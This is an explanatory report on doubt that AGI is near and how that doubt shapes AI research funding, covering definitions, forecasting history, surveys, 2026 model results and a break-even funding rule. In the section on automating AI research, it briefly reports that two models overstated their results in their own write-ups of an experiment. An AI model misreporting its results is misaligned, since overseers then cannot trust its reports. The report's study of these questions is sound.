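# Doubt that artificial general intelligence is near, and its effect on research funding

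## What AGI means and the different ways to doubt that it is near

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, at their level or above. The researchers who founded the field of AI in the 1950s wanted to build one. For most of the time since then, people outside the field and many inside it have doubted that anyone would do so soon. This doubt is usually called AGI scepticism. It affects research funding because AI research costs money long before it earns any, so funders have to judge what the research will produce. When enough of them expect little from it at the same time, the result can be an AI winter, a period in which funding for AI research and interest in it fall sharply.

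"Scepticism" covers several beliefs, which lead to different decisions about money. A person who thinks AGI is a century away and a person who expects it in five years but sees no profit in it may both decline to invest, and a newspaper may call both sceptics, even though they disagree about when AGI will arrive. Some definitions are needed to tell such people apart.

### Narrow and general systems

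The opposite of AGI is narrow AI, a system built for one task or a small family of tasks. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. AlphaFold, a system from Google's laboratory DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids better than any scientist can, but it cannot do unrelated tasks such as drafting a letter. Bergmann and Downie (2024) explain in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* that in the decades after the field's founding workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, programs for single tasks kept improving while human-like intelligence proved elusive. The term AGI, which caught on among researchers in the 2000s, distinguished the older goal of human-like intelligence from the narrow systems that had succeeded.

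Generality, the range of tasks a system can do, is separate from performance, which is how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, as Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. The first large language models (neural networks trained on very large amounts of text, the basis of systems such as ChatGPT and Claude) were general but barely articulate. Many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, a system that beats every human at nearly everything. Someone who uses the word that way will expect AGI later than someone who doesn't, even if they agree on every fact about the technology.

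### Definitions in use

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, gave the best-known definition of AGI in its 2018 charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a system must work largely on its own and do better than people across most paid work. It does not have to be conscious or think like a human.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) reviews nine earlier definitions of AGI. It grades performance in levels and classifies systems as narrow or general at each level, rather than setting a single threshold for AGI.

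| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
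| Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold | None |

A general system earns a level by reaching that standard on most cognitive tasks, so excelling at some tasks does not make up for falling short on too many others. The rating counts the ability to learn new tasks but not physical work. The definition of AGI at the start of this section is closest to the "Competent" row, which Morris and colleagues consider the best match for most earlier definitions.

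Whether ChatGPT counted as AGI in 2023 depended on the definition. Morris and colleagues at DeepMind rated the September 2023 version "Emerging AGI", their lowest level for a general system, because it wrote short essays and simple code as well as a competent adult but was unreliable at mathematics and facts. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in an essay that year that such models were already AGI, because generality was the property that mattered. ChatGPT did not meet the standard in OpenAI's charter, because it could not have done most of the economy's paid work. Morris and colleagues placed that standard at "Virtuoso", three levels above ChatGPT's rating. Virtuoso requires performance at the 99th percentile, which a system might not need to outperform the typical worker at most jobs. ChatGPT did not meet that lower standard either.

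Even if researchers agree on a percentile, they still have to decide which people the system must beat. The 2023 levels compare it with adults who already have the skill. A later DeepMind framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides intelligence into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and compares the system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Most of those adults cannot program at all, so a system could beat the median adult at writing software and still be worse than nearly every programmer.

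*Defining AI Agents*, a survey of such criteria, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the narrow–general division, arguing that generality comes in degrees and that five levels would describe it better than two categories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims that AGI has arrived, finds that DeepMind's levels have no fixed procedure for changing the levels or the choice of tests, so DeepMind keeps discretion over both.

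On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, then said "AGI has arrived". Neither statement included a definition, test or threshold for AGI, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes.

Astra looks strongest when AGI is defined by the ability to learn. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of puzzle tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Its latest test puts a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and it needed fewer actions than the median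 human tester on 96% of levels. The foundation still declined to call Astra AGI.

Leading AI models do less well on paid work. The research group Epoch AI gave them tasks that its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied for the lead with an average of 65% on the scoring rubric. Hong repeated the exercise with newer models in November, and none of the six met the standard that Epoch sets for employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). One research group's work is a small sample of the economy, but models also fell short on a broader test, the Remote Labor Index. It uses real freelance projects in 23 fields, from architecture to audio production, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result.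 According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), Claude Fable 5 passed on 16.1% of the projects in July 2026. The best system eight months earlier had passed on 2.5%.

Performance is also uneven within a single model. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, lists Astra's scores on several tests, including 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to real office work. Whether these results amount to AGI depends on whether a model is judged by its best results or its average performance, and the definition in OpenAI's own charter is closer to the average.

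### Who pays, and how soon is near

Six kinds of funder recur in the history of AI research.

- A government agency spends public money for a military, economic or scientific purpose and answers to politicians for it.
- An angel investor is a wealthy person who puts their own money into young companies.
- A venture capital fund invests a pool of other people's money in young companies and usually has to return it in about ten years.
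- A large company pays for research from its own funds and can use the results in its products.
- A philanthropist gives money for a purpose and does not expect it back.
- A buyer of public shares owns a small part of a listed company and can sell it on any trading day.

"Near" can mean anything from next year to this century. In this report, "near-term" means within about ten years of the date on which the person is speaking. Ten years is roughly the life of a venture capital fund, and it is long enough for a research programme to succeed or fail while the people who approved it are still around to ask. A researcher who in 1970 promised AGI by 1978 made a near-term prediction, and so does an executive who in 2026 promises it by 2030.

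### Five claims that share a name

People who call themselves AGI sceptics, or whom others call that, may hold any of five views:

1. AGI cannot be built (doubt about possibility).
2. AGI is possible but more than about ten years away (doubt about timing).
3. The approach now in use will not lead to AGI (doubt about method).
4. The term names nothing definite (doubt about the term).
5. Those who pay for AI research will not earn their money back, whether or not AGI arrives (doubt about returns).

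A simple question usually reveals which one a person holds.

People who doubt that AGI is possible think no amount of time, money or new ideas would produce it. Few people hold this view when AGI is defined by performance alone. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a computer following rules for shuffling Chinese symbols would not understand Chinese, however good its replies. He is sometimes thought to hold this view, but his argument concerns minds rather than performance. A machine that understood nothing could still do the work of an office, and would then count as AGI under every definition above.

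Doubt about when AGI will arrive depends on the date in question, whereas doubt that it is possible does not. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter once allowed that machines might overtake people someday but doubted that it would happen in the next couple of centuries. Someone with that view may have no such doubt about the year 2300.

People who doubt the method think a different design would bring AGI sooner. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, argued with Jacob Browning that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, however long it was trained. LeCun has also proposed another kind of system that would learn about the world more as animals and children do, so his objection is to the current approach and does not rule out AGI. Because the approach in use changes from year to year, anyone weighing a doubt about method has to check which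 year's method the doubter had in mind. The psychologist Gary Marcus, for example, spent nearly a decade arguing that AI needed explicit symbolic models of the world. When Astra turned out to build such models while solving puzzles, Marcus called this vindicating in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but denied that the results proved AGI.

Asking doubters what observation would count as AGI arriving shows whether they doubt the term itself. Two Australian academics criticised Brockman's claim in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales thinks the claim is false and can say what would show it. He offered to eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney rejected the claim because, she said, there is no stable definition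 to judge it against. The 2025 paper *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* compares the competing definitions, which vary a great deal. That variation is a reason to ask each speaker for a definition, but it does not show that every definition is empty. The charter's and DeepMind's are both vague about borderline cases, yet both were clear enough to judge the ChatGPT of 2023.

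The last question is whether a funder would invest if AGI were certain to arrive in five years. A funder who would still decline doubts the returns, so no forecast about the technology will change their mind.

### How far the claims are independent

With two exceptions, a person who accepts one of these claims can accept or reject the others. Someone who thinks AGI cannot be built must also doubt that the present approach will build it, and cannot hold the doubt about timing, which grants that AGI is possible. And someone who sincerely thinks the term names nothing should refuse to give a date for AGI. Otherwise, the doubts can be held separately, as some invented funders show.

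An angel investor might expect AGI within five years and still refuse to invest in it. She reasons that four or five laboratories will achieve it within months of one another, then cut prices to win customers until they barely cover the cost of running the machines. The public would get cheap intelligence, but shareholders would get nothing. She doubts the returns, not the possibility, timing or method of AGI, and faster progress would strengthen that doubt if it led more laboratories to achieve AGI at about the same time.

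The research director of a large company might think AGI is at least fifty years off and still fund an AGI laboratory, because work on general learning keeps producing better translation, better search and cheaper data centres, which together repay the budget every three years or so. He would count as a sceptic in a survey, although his spending looks like that of someone who expects AGI soon.

Other combinations are just as coherent. A government official may think that language models are a dead end but that a different design will reach AGI in eight years, and so move her budget to that design without changing the total. A venture capitalist may think that today's methods will reach AGI in twenty-five years with only bigger computers, but decline to invest because his fund has to repay its investors in ten. A stock market investor may find the word AGI meaningless and still buy shares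 in an AI company because of its sales. A philanthropist may be sure that nobody will make money from AGI and still give generously because she isn't seeking a profit.

A refusal to fund AI research, or a large grant for it, is therefore weak evidence of how near the funder thinks AGI is. Judging that requires knowing the funder's reasons, or at least what else the funder spent money on.

### Three ways to observe a belief

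Public statements, survey answers, and financial decisions are evidence of what people believe about AGI, but each can mislead for a different reason.

Many people who make public statements about AGI have something to gain. Brockman's company sells Astra, and Huang's company sells the chips that such models run on. A professor who has predicted failure for twenty years has a reputation at stake. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once contained a clause that the arrival of AGI would trigger. The two companies have since replaced the trigger with a fixed term, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), and Brockman now describes AGI as more of a mission-level or spiritual concept. Sam Altman, who runs the same company, calls it "very poorly defined", so the executives' remarks that month don't establish a single OpenAI view.

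Surveys ask many people the same question, and respondents have little reason to shade the truth. But nothing penalizes careless answers, and the results depend heavily on the wording. In an October 2023 survey, 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans in every possible task by 2047. Bergmann and Downie note that a similar survey a year earlier had put the date 13 years later. "Every possible task" is far stricter than OpenAI's "most economically valuable work", so a researcher could consistently answer 2047 to the survey and 2030 to a question based on OpenAI's charter. A 50% date also doesn't show how likely the researcher thinks earlier dates are. Someone who answers 2047 may well see a one-in-five chance of AGI within ten years, which is enough to matter to a funder.

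Investments are useful evidence of what people believe about AGI because investors lose money when they are wrong. But a single purchase reflects beliefs about dates, methods, competitors and prices, as well as constraints unrelated to belief. A pension fund may hold shares in AI companies because its rules require it to hold the whole market. A trader may buy because she expects to sell later to someone more optimistic. A graduate student who is certain that AGI is three years away may have no savings to bet.

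One person can therefore leave three pieces of evidence about her views that look contradictory. Imagine an economist who tells a reporter that talk of AGI is mostly hype, who in a survey gives it a 30% chance of arriving within ten years, and whose retirement account is full of technology shares because the default fund buys them. She has not lied to anyone, because she was describing the tone of the debate to the reporter and estimating a probability in the survey, and nobody asked her about the shares.

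### Dates, 1956 to 2026

| Date | Event | Funder most involved |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | The Dartmouth workshop launches artificial intelligence as a field | Philanthropic foundation |
| 1966 | A US advisory committee reports unfavourably on machine translation | Government agencies |
| 1973 | The mathematician James Lighthill criticises AI research in a report for a British research council | Government agency |
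| 1987 to 1993 | Spending falls on expert systems (programs built from specialists' rules) and on large state AI programmes | Government agencies, companies |
| 1997 | Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess | Large company |
| 2007 | Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin publish the book *Artificial General Intelligence* | Few of any kind |
| 2010 | Three founders start DeepMind | Venture capital, angel investors |
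| 2014 | Google buys DeepMind | Large company |
| 2015 | OpenAI begins as a non-profit laboratory | Philanthropists |
| 2019 | Microsoft makes its first investment in OpenAI | Large company |
| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Large company, venture capital |
| September 2026 | Brockman and Huang say that AGI has arrived or is arriving | Large companies, investors |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's record share sale coincides with record doubt about AI spending | Buyers of shares |

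## The arguments that AGI is not near, and the replies

People who doubt that AGI is near usually give one of four reasons: earlier forecasts of it failed, success at single tasks does not add up to general ability, present methods lack something essential, or many of the people who forecast AGI use the forecast to raise money. These reasons could all hold even if AGI is possible. Each rests on several premises, and the AI results of 2026 have weakened some of those premises but not others.

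### Past forecasts have failed

1. Since the 1950s, leading researchers have forecast human-level AI within a few decades.

Some early researchers did predict that machines would soon match the human mind. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, said in a 1957 talk that machines would "in a visible future" handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind, and that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which meant between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year in which machines would begin designing better machines and science would take off. By 1970 he expected a machine cleverer than any human in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than the date he had named in 1962.

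Popular histories make the record of AI forecasts look worse than it was. Muehlhauser (2016) traced the best-known forecasts to their sources in a review for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Writers often quote Simon's 1960 statement that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". But in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an advantage in some kinds of problem solving and in jobs that require dealing flexibly with rough surroundings, so he may not have meant human-level AI. Writers also often cite a 1970 article in *Life* magazine that quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong. But in 1967 Minsky did write that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially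 solved" within a generation.

Other researchers were more cautious at the time. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field estimated when computers would have adult human intelligence: 27% chose 20 years or less, 32% chose 20 to 50 years, and 42% chose more than 50. After that, the optimists mostly stopped making public predictions. Muehlhauser reports that a search for forecasts published by individuals found only three from 1971 to 1992, and he thinks the excitement of the early 1980s was about expert systems, which did not need to be general.

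2. Every forecast whose date has passed was wrong.

The forecasts that named an early date have failed, but forecasts of later dates can't have failed yet. The 42% who in 1972 expected to wait more than 50 years were right, since nobody had built AGI, on most definitions, by 2022. The record is therefore stronger evidence against confident optimism than against forecasting in general.

A forecast can also miss its date and come true later. Simon predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, and it took forty, until 1997. If his 1960 forecast, which gave twenty years, also takes four times as long, it will come true in 2040. One case is too little evidence for a correction factor, but the forecast may still come true around then.

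3. Today's forecasts are of the same kind as the ones that failed.

The best support for this argument is Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), which found that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of amateurs and from old forecasts that had already failed. Experts and amateurs alike most often predicted that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. If people say "about twenty years" no matter what year it is, their forecasts probably reflect habit more than evidence.

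The sample was poor, though. Muehlhauser examined a later version of the collection, with 65 forecasts, and found that 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, futurists who knew each other from 1990s mailing lists, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. These forecasts were easy for the compilers to find, but researchers in machine learning might have given a different picture.

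Katja Grace and colleagues have repeatedly surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, starting in 2016 and including a survey in October 2023. They asked these researchers when machines would beat humans at every task and, separately, when machines could take over every occupation.

| Survey | Researchers | Even chance that machines beat people at every task | Even chance of full automation of all occupations |
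|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date researchers gave for machines being able to do every task barely moved between 2016 and 2022. Nearly all of the change came in the following year, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Good's dates had moved in the opposite direction. A person who always says "twenty years" would not produce this pattern, so the researchers were responding to something.

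Sceptics can also find support in the table. The 2047 date was 24 years away when the researchers gave it, which is within the window that Armstrong and Sotala found popular. The two columns are also hard to reconcile. A machine that beats people at every task could do every job, yet the 2023 dates were 69 years apart. The wording of the question changed the answers far more than seven years of progress in AI did. All of these answers predate the results of 2026, and they come from people who study AI, which takes different skills from forecasting it.

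4. So today's forecasts will fail too.

The record alone supports a weaker conclusion. Suppose someone knew only that researchers had worked on AI for 70 years without reaching AGI. Laplace's rule of succession, an old method for estimating chances from past trials, starts by treating every possible yearly chance of success as equally likely. After *n* years without success, it puts the chance of success within the next *m* years at *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). For the next ten years that is 10/81, or about 12%. This estimate is well below even odds but well above zero, and it leaves out all knowledge of the machines themselves.

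Doubters have been wrong too. In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, TNW's *The AGI hype train is running out of steam* reported that the investor Peter Thiel thought Silicon Valley had lost enthusiasm for AGI, and that scientists were increasingly sceptical.

Failed forecasts are still a good reason to distrust anyone's confident date for AGI, early or late. They are now a weaker reason to expect no AGI by 2036, because doubters today can test the systems, while people in 1965 had little to judge by except researchers' hopes.

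### Single tasks do not add up to general ability

1. Machines have mastered tasks that seemed to demand general intelligence, using programs that could do nothing else.

Chess is the standard example. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck recalled that young AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s thought understanding the essence of great chess would reveal "the core of human intellectual behavior". When Deep Blue later beat Kasparov, researchers learned little from it about anything except chess.

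The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had expected this. In "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, he described how work on game playing, translation and problem solving had succeeded quickly on simple cases and then stalled on harder ones. Many AI researchers dismissed him. Muehlhauser expected to agree with them, but after reading the report he judged its criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons.

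Dreyfus tended to overstate his conclusion. He often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when, as Muehlhauser points out, he meant a computer running the hand-written symbolic rules of the time. His argument was strong against those programs, but it does not necessarily apply to a system that learns from examples.

2. A run of such successes is no sign that general ability is close.

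Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, made this case in *Why AI is harder than we think* (2021), which lists four fallacies behind over-optimistic forecasts. One is the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum, so that every better program is a step towards AGI. Dreyfus had called this the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell also blamed the field's cycles of optimism and disappointment partly on "our limited understanding of the nature and complexity of intelligence itself".

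AI researchers have long replied that critics stop counting a task as intelligence once a machine can do it, a pattern called the "AI effect". The computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. By that definition, no machine's achievement could prove a sceptic wrong.

The reply that critics are moving the goalposts is fair when someone names a test and withdraws it after a machine passes, but it is weaker for chess. People had treated chess as a sign of general ability because the two often go together in humans. Deep Blue was good evidence that a machine can play chess well without general ability, so it was reasonable to drop chess as a test. Whether a critic is moving the goalposts depends partly on what else the winning machine can do.

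3. Recent successes are more of the same.

This was easier to believe before 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checkers. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

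The comparison with Deep Blue fails because Claude is a general language model. The model family that produced the proof can also summarise contracts, and people use it to write letters and software. A critic who now treats mathematics as a weaker sign of general intelligence, because only a narrow system could have produced the proof, would be factually wrong.

Other objections are stronger. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, notes that nobody has a version of the proof that a person can read. Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". This affects what mathematicians learn from the proof, but not whether it is correct. Formal mathematics also suits machines unusually well, because a proof-checker catches any wrong step. Graphic design has no equivalent check. Even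 Claude Fable 5 failed most of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects in July, and Import AI (2026) gives pass rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8.

Sceptics can also point to models' failures at tasks that nearly anyone can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are simple for people and that make a leading model look absurd when it fails. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. At least one of five strong models had to fail each starting question. Four people then tried it with pen and paper, and the researchers kept it only if at least three answered correctly.

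The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Individual people got 90.8% of the starting questions right, usually in about a minute. The comparison is rough because people did not attempt the variants that the researchers built from those questions. Still, the best models did at least as well as people on questions that were supposed to favour people.

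The models tended to do worse on the types of question that people did better on (rank correlation −0.64). People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models had most trouble with tasks that people found easy, such as counting objects and reading text in pictures. These results support another of Mitchell's points, that it is a fallacy to assume that what is easy for people is easy for machines.

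4. So AGI is not near.

This argument is partly outdated, because AI systems in late 2026 are no longer limited to one task each. But success at one kind of task is still a poor guide to success at another, even for the same model. Proving the Riemann hypothesis or miscounting mugs is therefore weak evidence about how many office jobs a model could do. Direct tests of paid work are better evidence, and scores on one such test, the Remote Labor Index, are still low but rising fast.

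### Present methods lack something essential

1. AGI needs an ability that present systems do not have.

Sceptics disagree about which abilities current AI systems lack. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, convened a panel of 24 experienced researchers between summer 2024 and spring 2025. According to the news site The Decoder, the gaps listed in the panel's report include long-term planning, learning continuously after training, and a structured memory for past events.

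A system may also have an ability but use it unreliably, which from the outside can look like lacking the ability. *Humanity's First Exam* helps to distinguish the two. Kelly and colleagues grouped each starting question with three close variants, sampled each model's answer six times per question, and estimated how often the model would get all four questions right on four tries each. This standard is severe, because a model that was right 99% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would get all sixteen answers right only 85% of the time. The five best models averaged 85.8%, and the weakest of the 18 scored 18.6%. There is no human figure for comparison because nobody answered the same question repeatedly.

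When one of the top 12 models made mistakes on a group of four questions, it usually did so on only one of them and got the other three right every time. Most of the failures therefore do not look like a missing ability, since a model that couldn't count would fail all four.

Vision is a more plausible gap. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning did little to prevent them. When Kelly and colleagues cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 points on vision questions. But the gap is closing. GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9% for consistency on vision questions, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 90.2%.

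2. Making present systems bigger will not supply it.

The usual evidence for this is a survey that accompanied the panel's work (AAAI, 2025), in which 76% answered that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Of the 475 respondents, 67% gave a university as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students. Just over half lived in North America.

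The sample is decent, but respondents chose which themes to answer, so the 76% may not hold for all 475. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body, where AAAI warned about self-selection. Respondents were doubting the present approach, and many had another in mind. Among those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning built on explicit rules and logic.

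Several news sites reported a different finding. Ticong (2025) stated in the headline of *Billions of Dollars Down the Drain?* that 76% of AI researchers consider AGI an "unrealistic goal". The opening paragraph was more careful and described doubt about current approaches, but Ticong then considered what investors would lose if AGI itself proved unrealistic. The article thus moved from doubt about current methods to doubt, or something close to it, that AGI is possible, and then to doubt about investors' returns. The survey question mentioned neither the possibility of AGI nor the returns on investment.

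Other headlines changed the finding in different ways. Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions Into a Dead End* kept the focus on method but replaced "unlikely" with a much more certain claim. The Decoder's headline narrowed "current AI approaches" to language models. Eight days after Ticong's eWeek article, RTInsights, which has the same owner as eWeek, covered the survey under the title *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025). It also reported that most respondents did not support halting AGI research, which suggests that they had not given up on the goal.

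Most of the researchers who answered the survey doubted scaling in early 2025. Models have improved a great deal since, but that does not settle whether those researchers were right, because laboratories change their training techniques as well as the size of their models, and outsiders rarely know which change produced a given gain.

3. No replacement is close.

People often leave out this premise, but without it, doubt about method does not imply doubt about timing. The AAAI question about scaling did not cover the premise.

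The premise has some historical support. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that tasks such as pattern recognition might need a different type of computer, in which no single component had a simple, describable function, a description that fits modern neural networks. In 1963 he expected no spectacular results from imitating the brain's neurons within a decade or two. He was right on both points, and the results took about half a century.

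Researchers can now get help from AI systems, which Shannon could not. If these systems could invent better ways of training AI, a replacement might come soon. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI that gives a model the chance to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent paper it has never seen. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15% of the human technique's gain, and Claude Fable 5 reached 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the technique, so their results can't be fairly compared with the others.

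This is one technique, and a model might do better with another. But an experiment in August 2026 by the AI company Prime Intellect supports the same conclusion. Its agents had to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as few steps as possible, starting from a baseline of 3,290 steps. They knew a better method existed but had to find it themselves. They made large gains, mostly by improving the optimiser, the part of the program that adjusts the model's internal numbers, but found no fundamentally new method.

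Feedback is one likely reason that Claude could help prove the Riemann hypothesis while related models failed to invent a training trick. A proof-checker can check every step cheaply and with certainty, whereas a machine learning experiment costs money, takes hours, and often gives a noisy result that a careless researcher can mistake for success.

The trend gives sceptics less support. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. If they are right, a single disappointing test from October may soon be out of date.

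4. So AGI is not near.

This argument has held up best of the four, provided that the missing ability is inventing new methods. Versions that rest on AI systems' elementary mistakes are much weaker than they once were. Even the stronger version gives more reason to doubt the present approach than to doubt that AGI will arrive within ten years, because nobody has shown that a replacement must take long to develop.

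### The people who forecast AGI raise money on it

1. The people who forecast AGI soonest profit from the forecast.

Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI saw systems that "start to point to AGI" coming into view, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought AGI might arrive as early as 2026. The report added that such predictions help to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing and energy. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, argues that the promise of imminent AGI also skews debates about AI's effects on society. Objections to how companies build AI can seem petty if people expect it to solve everything soon.

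However, Good and Simon had no company to finance, and they were as optimistic as any modern executive long before anyone could buy shares in an AI laboratory. People can therefore be optimistic about their own field without needing to attract investors.

2. People who profit from a forecast overstate it.

Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, admitted to *Fortune* in 1982 that when funding was scarce, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Researchers had to make large promises to get funding, and each promise made it harder to keep the next one modest.

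A forecast from someone who stands to gain by making it should be discounted according to how likely they would be to make it if it were false. Suppose an outsider thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years. A chief executive would publicly forecast this with 90% probability if it were true and 80% if it were false, because investors like the forecast either way. Hearing the forecast should raise the outsider's estimate to about 22%. If a researcher with nothing to gain would make the same forecast with 60% probability if it were true and 15% if it were false, hearing it from the researcher instead should raise the estimate from 20% to 50%.

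The numbers are invented, but the point is general. A speaker's strong interest can make a forecast almost worthless as evidence, but the forecast is evidence for the opposite only if the speaker is more likely to make it when it is false. The objection that Altman "would say that" is therefore a reason to ignore his forecast, but it doesn't justify expecting AGI later than one did before hearing him.

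It is also not always obvious which claims serve a company's interests. AAAI reports a concern that companies stress extreme outcomes to make their work seem important and to distract from harms they already cause. But it also asks whether a company benefits from saying that its technology will end humanity.

3. People who doubt the forecast have nothing to gain.

This is the weakest premise in the argument. Yann LeCun, a well-known critic of language models, left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company to build a different kind of system. Its investors have to believe that the present approach will fall short. He may well be right, and he held the view for years before he had a company, but by the standard sceptics apply to Altman, he is now an interested party.

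Academics also have an interest in the answer, though a less obvious one. Universities mostly can't afford to build the leading models, as AAAI acknowledges, so a researcher who works on symbolic reasoning has reason to hope that scale is not enough. AAAI also recalls that AI researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future after earlier AI winters, and before deep learning took off, many in machine learning wouldn't use the phrase "artificial intelligence". Somebody trained in that culture may sound more sceptical in public than in private. This doesn't show that the 76% were wrong, but their answers should be discounted too, though probably less than a chief executive's.

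4. So the doubters are more likely to be right.

Even if we discount what both sides say, some evidence doesn't depend on anyone's honesty, and there is now more of it. Alpöge works for Anthropic and announced the Riemann proof in the month of the company's record share sale, which is a strong conflict of interest. But nobody has to trust Alpöge, because anyone with a computer can check the Lean code, and mathematicians outside Anthropic have done so.

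Evidence is also more credible when it goes against the interest of the person presenting it. Kelly and colleagues work at Google, yet they published a test on which Google's flagship model came fifth, behind three of OpenAI's. Their results also give sceptics some of their best evidence. Statements made without evidence, such as Jensen Huang's in September, deserve as much suspicion as the promises of Winston's day.

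## How doubt about AGI changes a funding decision

Funders who doubt that AGI is near may still fund research on it, because their decisions also depend on what they would gain from success, how long they can wait, and what they expect other funders to do. A short calculation shows when doubt is enough to make a funder refuse, and why two funders with the same beliefs about AGI can decide differently.

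### The break-even rule

Suppose a project costs C today and has a chance p of succeeding. Success would be worth W to the funder, but only after T years. Later money is worth less than money today, because the funder could have invested today's money elsewhere in the meantime. The discount rate, r, is the yearly return the funder requires, and dividing W by (1 + r)^T converts it into today's money. The project is worth funding if:

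p × W / (1 + r)^T > C

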